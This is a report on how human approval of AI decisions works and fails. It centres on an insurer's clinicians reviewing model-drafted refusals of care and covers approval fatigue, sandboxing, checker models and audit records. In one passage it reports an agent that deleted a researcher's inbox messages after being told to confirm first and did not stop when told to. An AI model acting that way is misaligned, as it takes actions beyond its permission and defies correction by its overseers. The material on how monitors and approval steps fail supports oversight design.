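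The standing rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 54% for the model and 60% for having a person approve or reject every action. People chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Some of these were minor, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have approved them because they seemed helpful.

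One-way approval could also bias the insurer's clinicians. If the model approves all the easy requests, clinicians see only the requests it declined to approve, and they may start to treat being sent a request as a hint to refuse it. The insurer could also send them some requests that the model would have approved, without marking which ones. This would also let clinicians see some ordinary recoveries.

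### Two reviewers

If one reviewer catches 40% of the model's errors, adding a second who is equally good and whose lapses are unrelated would raise the share caught to 64%, because both would miss only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The benefit shrinks if both have read the same draft, so the second reviewer should work from the file, without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's answer.

It also matters which cases get a second review. In Utah's prescription pilot, the second doctor sees only the renewals that the first has questioned, and so can't catch a dangerous one that the first missed. An insurer worried about wrongful refusals should have a second clinician review the cases that the first wants to refuse.

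Finally, the insurer needs a rule for when the clinicians disagree. If either clinician can prevent a refusal, fewer patients will wrongly lose care, but the insurer will pay for more days that patients didn't need. If each clinician wrongly objects to 2% of correct refusals, the pair will block almost 4%. That is acceptable when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than an unnecessary payment. Pan and colleagues would reserve second reviews for cases that are severe, irreversible, urgent, uncertain, disputed or especially prone to bias, because there will never be enough doctors to review everything twice.

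### How approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is easiest to see among programmers because coding agents ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The same people can therefore be quite critical when they have something substantial to consider.

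Most requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

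The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they were probably less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is very poor for a safeguard.

Clicking "approve" without reading is a fairly natural response to the incentives, because careful reading almost always leads to the same click. Suppose a programmer gets 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a decision took about 33 seconds. At that pace, reviewing every request would take almost two hours a day, and the programmer would come across a dangerous command about once a week, after roughly nine hours of reading.

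Approval requests are also often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

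Knowing about the risks does not seem to protect people from approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't. People who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone were no more careful than others. The developers reported their own behavior, and the more experienced ones may simply have been more honest.

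The insurer's clinicians sign one draft per patient. But if every draft comes with the same bare "approve refusal?" box, and nearly all of them look fine, the clinicians have much the same reasons to stop reading as someone who signs 200 an hour.

### When an agent should stop and ask

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often and about more important things. One way is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where its mistakes can do little damage. The agent needs permission only to act outside the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. Sandboxing works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

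Asking only at the end is a poor alternative, because everything after a mistake may need redoing. If an agent takes 12 steps and has a 3% chance of going wrong at each, it has a 31% chance of making at least one mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that places checks where they minimise the total expected time, including the time to find and correct a mistake and redo the later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

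That method minimises time, but a mistake made quickly can be impossible to undo. The insurer's agent can look up a patient's coverage ten times without harming anyone, but it can't take back a refusal once the patient has read it. It should therefore stop for approval before it sends a letter, even if the check saves no time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that approval requests make clear whether an action is reversible, and that people be able to reject an agent's whole approach and not only its next step. They also warn that someone who has approved the same thing 20 times may be tired rather than have a lasting preference.

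Reversible steps can still need a check if later steps build on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the mistakes behind 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical mistake occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. Restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A person who reviews the plan can catch some of these mistakes before the agent acts on them.

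Software outside the agent must also enforce the approval step by blocking the action until a person approves it, because an agent can ignore an instruction to wait. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing approval checkpoints into the specification of the whole application so that the surrounding software enforces them. Their prototype shows that this is feasible, but not that people make better decisions at the checkpoints.

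### A second model as the checker

If people tire of checking, another model can do some of it. Anthropic's automatic check, itself a model, blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the company had also shown to human testers. The testers caught only six that the model would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943. However, the testers saw just the text of each command and had no separate source of information, unlike a clinician who can phone a patient. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

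A checker that blocks many dangerous actions may also block good ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgements from five models checking another model's recommendations. In one task, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The recommended restaurant either met all the criteria or failed one, and whenever it failed one, the checker had a customer review that showed the failure.

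The researchers varied how much the first model appeared to explain its work. The checker saw anything from the recommendation alone to eight steps of explanation, including a claim that the first model had re-examined the criterion the restaurant failed.

The detailed account led the checkers to reject more correct recommendations, though they caught at least 99% of the errors with or without it. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. A longer account contains more claims, and some of the models seemed to treat any claim they couldn't confirm as false.

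The effect was mostly in three open-weight models, whose developers let others download them. One of these, from Alibaba, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and was just as confident when it was wrong. Two Claude models changed much less. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced wrongful rejections in all five models, but the three open-weight models still rejected more correct recommendations as the account got longer. The experiment used only 19 tasks, all about restaurants, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other work. It also does not show whether a detailed account would hide an error that no visible evidence contradicted.

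False alarms matter because a person usually has to deal with them. Suppose the insurer's model writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and the checker flags all 50. If it also flags 39% of the correct drafts, clinicians get about 420 flagged drafts. If it flags 60% of the correct drafts, clinicians get 620, of which 8% are wrong. They will soon learn to dismiss the flags.

Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the first model's account before the checker sees it, labelling what each piece of evidence is about, and testing checkers on work known to be good. In 72% of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A checker could therefore search the patient's file for entries that the draft contradicts or omits, and show them to the clinician to judge whether they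 matter.

### Matching the pattern to the task

Organisations have begun to use different oversight arrangements for different work. *Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) studied eight organisations that use generative AI and found three recurring arrangements. In the first, the model makes a recommendation and the user verifies it. In the second, people do the main work and the model contributes at set points. In the third, the model carries out a series of steps while people supervise at certain checkpoints and handle exceptions. The study relates six characteristics of a task to the arrangement that organisations consider workable, and explains why using the same oversight for everything fails. However, the arrangement an organisation considers workable may not be the one that catches the most errors.

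People who choose their own level of oversight don't seem to match it very closely to the task. In a study by Wu and colleagues, developers rated how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. If clinicians are similar, a patient's protection could depend more on which clinician reviews the file than on what is at stake, so the insurer should set the level of review itself.

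Half of these developers required an extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, and sampling afterwards depends on having a record. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system for writing medication instructions that combines human review with monitoring. Automatic checks send doubtful instructions to a person before release, while supervisors watch for trends, such as reviewers repeatedly correcting the same kind of mistake. The researchers have built the system but not yet tested it with users.

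Sampling suits decisions that the organisation makes in large numbers and can reverse, such as small benefit payments, but it usually comes too late for a patient who has been refused care.

### The insurer's approval step, redesigned

The insurer could combine these patterns for the request for ten more days as follows.

1. Before anyone decides, the model lists what is missing from the file and asks the facility for it. It also asks two questions that files seldom answer: whether the patient could manage at home, and how soon home nursing could start. A nurse replies that the patient lives on the fourth floor and the lift is broken.

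2. If a clinician ordered the ten days and the model's chance of being right is above the insurer's escalation threshold for approvals, the insurer pays for all of them without further review. Every other request goes to one of the insurer's clinicians, along with a few unmarked ones that the model would have approved.

3. The clinician sees the request, the exact wording of the patient's policy, the relevant passages from the file and a list of anything still missing. The full file is one click away. The clinician notes how far the patient can walk safely and whether they would be safe at home.

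4. Only then does the screen show the model's best case for paying and its best case for refusing, with each claim linked to an entry in the file. A second model, which has seen the claims but not the first model's account of its work, lists important entries that neither case mentions. If both cases have left out Tuesday's fall on the stairs, it should appear here.

5. The clinician can pay for all ten days, propose paying for fewer or none, ask a question, or pass the request to a manager who can waive the policy's limit. Each choice takes the same number of clicks, and the clinician must name the fact that settled it.

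6. If the clinician wants to pay for fewer than ten days, someone phones the patient, and a second clinician decides from the file and a note of the call. The insurer pays for all ten days unless both clinicians would pay for fewer.

7. The model now writes the letter from the clinicians' reasons, and the first clinician approves the exact text. Software outside the agent blocks the letter until then, and cancels the approval if anyone changes the text or a new medical note arrives before it goes out.

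8. Every week, other clinicians decide a random sample of past requests again without seeing the original outcome, including some that the model approved alone. They report repeated mistakes to the manager responsible for the model, who has the power to suspend it.

This approval step takes more clinician time than a signature but much less than reviewing everything. Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 requests a day and sends 300 to clinicians, who spend 20 minutes on each. That is 100 hours of work a day, enough for 13 clinicians. If the clinicians want to refuse or reduce 60 of the requests, the phone calls and second reviews might add half an hour each, bringing the total to 130 hours, or 17 clinicians, before counting the weekly sample. Having one clinician spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 requests would take 42 clinicians.

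If the insurer can't afford four more clinicians, it should first drop the notes in step 3 and the paired arguments in step 4, because the evidence for them is weakest. It should keep the source passages, the list of missing records and the phone call, which give the clinician a chance to learn something the model left out or was never given.

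## How to measure whether human approval works

To find out whether its redesigned approval step protects patients, the insurer must first decide what to compare the combined performance of its clinicians and model with. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards. The first requires people working with an AI to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than they would without it.

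An arrangement can meet one standard and fail the other, as in this invented example:

| | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the model | Better than the model? | No worse than the clinicians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 95% right | 80% right | 90% right | No | Yes |
| Poor model | 60% right | 80% right | 72% right | Yes | No |

The clinicians change some of the good model's right answers to wrong ones. They catch some of the poor model's errors but adopt others they would not have made themselves. The people who judged heart sounds failed the first standard while their AI was reliable and the second after it got worse.

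The insurer needs the first standard to decide whether to keep the clinicians, and the second to decide whether to keep the model. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. People may take over when a system fails, catch its individual errors, or work with it to perform better than either would alone. Only the last guarantees that an arrangement meets both standards. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so counting correct decisions is not enough.

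Even that count can be difficult, because a judge who demands cash bail never learns whether the defendant would have behaved well if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked around it using 1,891 bail hearings in Wisconsin, where they randomized whether the judge saw a recommendation based on a conventional risk score.

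Because the choice was random, both groups of hearings should include about the same proportion of people who would behave well if released. If each group has 1,000 hearings, and 600 people released without bail behave well in the first group and 620 in the second, then the judge needlessly demanded bail from about 20 fewer people in the second, although nobody can tell who they were. Wrongful releases can be observed, so the researchers could compare total errors between the groups.

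Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following it automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. On those two outcomes, the judge with the recommendation roughly met both standards, but the recommendation appears to have added nothing.

### Approval and override rates

Most organisations can easily count approvals, but a high approval rate and a low override rate can result from either a good model or an inattentive reviewer. A higher override rate does not by itself show that review works, because the reviewer may be overriding correct drafts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and two clinicians each review them all and override 50, a rate of 5%. The first overrides 45 wrong drafts and 5 right ones. The second picks drafts at random and so overrides two or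 three wrong ones and about 47 right ones.

A target of 5% would encourage the insurer's clinicians to behave like the second one. The rate is more useful as a reason to look further. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes early advice from the British regulator that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The insurer therefore needs other evidence of how well its clinicians assess the AI's outputs.

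### Inserted errors

The most direct test is to put known errors into some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether AI systems that review scientific papers could catch 357 errors inserted into papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The researchers classified the errors by type and by severity, from subtle to blatant. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. Nearly all the systems did better on blatant errors, so a test made up mostly of those would overstate a reviewer's ability.

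For the insurer, the types of mistake might include a false statement that the patient walks unaided, a clause from the wrong policy, and a missing entry about a fall. Mistakes the model has made are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

No patient should be refused care because of a test, so the insurer should use closed cases or have its software hold back the result. Clinicians should know that tests take place but not which files they involve. The insurer also shouldn't insert errors too often. A clinician who finds an error in one file out of ten will probably read more carefully than one who expects an error in one out of a thousand, so the test would overstate how well the approval step normally works.

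A few tests give only a rough estimate of how well one clinician catches errors. If a clinician catches 14 errors out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If the whole team catches 140 out of 200, the range for the team narrows to 63% to 76%. The insurer can therefore learn whether its approval step works long before it can rank its clinicians fairly.

### Catching errors or just rejecting more

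A reviewer could pass a test that contained only inserted errors by rejecting every draft, so the insurer also has to include drafts it knows to be right and count the wrongful overrides. It can then use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's ability from their general readiness to reject. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong drafts from right ones. The criterion measures how much evidence they need before they reject one.

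Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here, *H* is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejects, and *F* is the share of right drafts they reject. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. A reviewer who rejects drafts at random has a *d′* of 0, however many they reject.

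For 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, three clinicians might compare like this:

| Clinician | *H* | *F* | *d′* | Criterion | Wrong drafts caught | Right drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 40 | 190 |
| Ben | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 25 | about 48 |
| Carla | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 25 | 190 |

Ana and Ben are almost equally good at telling wrong drafts from right ones, but Ana rejects drafts more readily. If a manager told Ben to be more sceptical, he would catch at most 15 more errors but also reject about 140 more good drafts. Carla has a different problem, and may need training or easier access to the file.

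The insurer's choice between Ana and Ben depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than an unnecessary payment. If all mistakes were equally bad, the insurer should use neither, because the model alone would leave 50 wrong decisions, compared with about 73 with Ben and 200 with Ana.

Measuring the criterion can also reveal a change that doesn't show up in accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI but received no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present, so their mistakes shifted towards false alarms. People with more knowledge of the task were better at telling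 whether the theme was present, but their criterion was no different.

The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the effect may differ in size for clinicians. With a similar shift at the insurer, clinicians would refuse care on weaker evidence, even if they made no more mistakes in total. The insurer could check for this shift by giving some clinicians the same files without a draft.

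### Reading time and appeals

The time a clinician spends on a case is informative only when compared with the time needed to read the file. The insurer could estimate that time by asking a few clinicians to decide sample cases without a draft. If they need eight to fifteen minutes and reviewers usually sign after 90 seconds, most reviewers cannot have done the same work. The insurer could also check whether review time increases with file length. A reviewer who takes two minutes over both 20 pages and 200 pages is probably reading only the draft.

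A long review proves less than a short one, because the clinician may have the file open while doing something else. More time spent thinking doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, and those who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

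Appeals also provide evidence, but it is skewed. If the insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 90 win, the insurer learns of about 90 wrongful refusals and almost nothing about the 9,900 patients who did not appeal. It could estimate the number of wrongful refusals among them from the random second decisions in its redesigned approval step. If other clinicians would have approved 20 out of 200 of these patients' requests, the insurer may have wrongly refused about 990 of the 9,900.

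Appeals can reveal facts that a second reading of the file can't. For example, a patient may mention a broken lift that was never in the file. The insurer should therefore record how many appeals succeed and why each one does. Appeals won't reveal wrongful approvals, because patients have no reason to contest them.

### How much review a model needs

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also stated its confidence, and cases below a chosen confidence level went to a person.

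OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To raise reliability to 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which cases it had got wrong. An insurer with 1,000 requests a day and 20 minutes for each review would need 32 more hours of review a day with GPT-5.4, or four more clinicians.

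The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share accepted × accuracy on those) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success on those)

If a model handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, it contributes 56 percentage points to overall accuracy. To reach 76%, the reviewers must get two-thirds of the remaining cases right. READY can calculate this break-even figure for any system, so the insurer has a definite standard to test its clinicians against.

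That test is necessary because the review rates for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 depend on an assumed reviewer success rate, which the researchers did not measure. Measuring it on ordinary cases might give too optimistic a result, because the cases a model passes on to reviewers are probably harder than average.

Chatrath and colleagues also guard against picking a confidence threshold that happens to suit the test cases. They choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on cases they had set aside. The arrangement passes only if the lower end of the statistical estimate is above the target, and any later change requires testing on new cases. A target of 76% would be far too low for refusals of care, but the insurer could use the same procedure with a higher target.

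A passing test result also goes out of date. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of trials that measure how AI affects human performance. The experts described problems that included models changing during a study and participants' skill with AI changing. The insurer should record the model version it tested and repeat the tests after each update.

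### Reviewers who gain or lose skill

Reviewers can change even if the model doesn't. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects that a trial should separate. Imagine that clinicians who have never used a model get 80% of cases right. They get 86% right when they first use it, 83% after a year of use, and 76% if the insurer then takes it away:

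- The immediate effect is a gain of 6 points, from 80% to 86%.
- The habituation effect is a loss of 3 points, from 86% to 83%.
- The global effect, which compares long use with no use, is a gain of 3 points.
- The skilling effect, which compares people who have lost the model with people who never had it, is a loss of 4 points.

A short trial would detect the 6-point gain but miss the rest. Of the 274 randomised trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes. They recommend giving some people the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and introducing or withdrawing it at different times for everyone else.

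They also criticise trials that switch the tool on and off between one decision-maker's cases, because using the tool in some cases may affect that person's later decisions without it. The Wisconsin bail trial used this design. An earlier analysis found no sign of the problem there, but it may have had too few cases to detect it.

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres, where the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found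 at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The second group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate. But the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and Sánchez points out that seasonal variation or an existing trend could also have played a part.

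A Norwegian follow-up found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. These are the shares in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
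|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. However, two of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies after losing the AI, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary loss would still matter to an insurer whose model fails suddenly, because its clinicians would have been using the model the day before.

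A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, it covered three years and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI, but the result still suggests that loss of skill is not inevitable.

None of these studies involved generative AI. A doctor using software that marks growths still has to steer the camera and examine the bowel, whereas a clinician given a finished draft may skip most of the thinking. Every month, the insurer could give each clinician a few files without a draft and compare the results with those from before it introduced the model. To separate loss of skill from other changes, it would also need results from some clinicians who never used the model.

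### When there is no right answer

Error detection, wrongful overrides, *d′* and READY's reliability don't work for judgement calls that have no right answer. If the insurer treated the majority view of ten clinicians as correct, it would be measuring conformity, and a lone dissenter might have the better argument. The insurer can still check the facts behind the judgement, such as whether the clinician knew about the fall.

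Another measure is deference, meaning how far the model's recommendation changes what people decide. The agreement rate overstates deference because people often make the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings where the judge saw it and 69.9% of hearings where the judge did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore attribute only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement to the recommendation.

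McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, similarly describe people's responses in terms of whether they comply with a recommendation and what they would decide without one. The insurer could take closed files on which reasonable clinicians disagree and randomly add a draft that recommends paying, a draft that recommends refusing, or no draft. The results might be:

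| Draft | Clinicians who would pay |
|---|---|
| Recommends paying | 70% |
| None | 50% |
| Recommends refusing | 35% |

If nobody does the opposite of what a draft recommends, 35% would pay and 30% would refuse regardless of the draft, and the other 35% would follow it. In the trial with analysts, a coin toss served the same purpose by picking the options the agent argued for.

A figure of 35% would show the insurer that the model's usual preference determines the outcome of many of these cases. Someone with the authority to set policy should then decide whether that preference is right. The figure would not prove that the clinicians are careless, because the drafts may contain good arguments.

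### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor can't repeat these tests on past decisions without records of what happened in each case. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* reports that the British regulator's draft guidance calls for clear records of how and when a person was involved. The records need to show the review time for each file, because an average of about five minutes could come from spending ten minutes on half the files and a few seconds on the rest.

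The ICO's *Human review* recommends that organisations log each override with the reasons for it, and record what reviewers considered. Approvals need equally detailed records, because any errors reviewers missed will be among the approved decisions.

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The model's version, the exact draft and the file as it stood that day | Whether the reviewer could have found the error |
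| The reviewer's identity, the pages they opened and the times | Whether they had a chance to consider the case |
| The decision, the reasons and any changes to the draft | What the reviewer contributed |
| Caseloads, time targets and any penalties for overrides | Whether the organisation made careful review possible |
| All results from inserted errors and cases decided without a draft | Whether reviewers catch errors and keep their skills |
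| Appeals and random second decisions | How many mistakes took effect |

If an agent did the work, the auditor also needs a record of every step. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one team of agents, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An auditor who saw only that answer might look for a reasoning error that never happened.

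The auditor also needs to know who was supposed to do what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who monitors a system, which warning signs they receive and how they may respond. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

The insurer should write down its sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate before testing, so that it can't adjust them to suit the results. The auditor should choose the cases to inspect, because the insurer could pick only those in which a clinician phoned the patient. If the auditor finds that a reviewer has been signing without reading, the insurer must be able to find that reviewer's other decisions and have someone else redo them.
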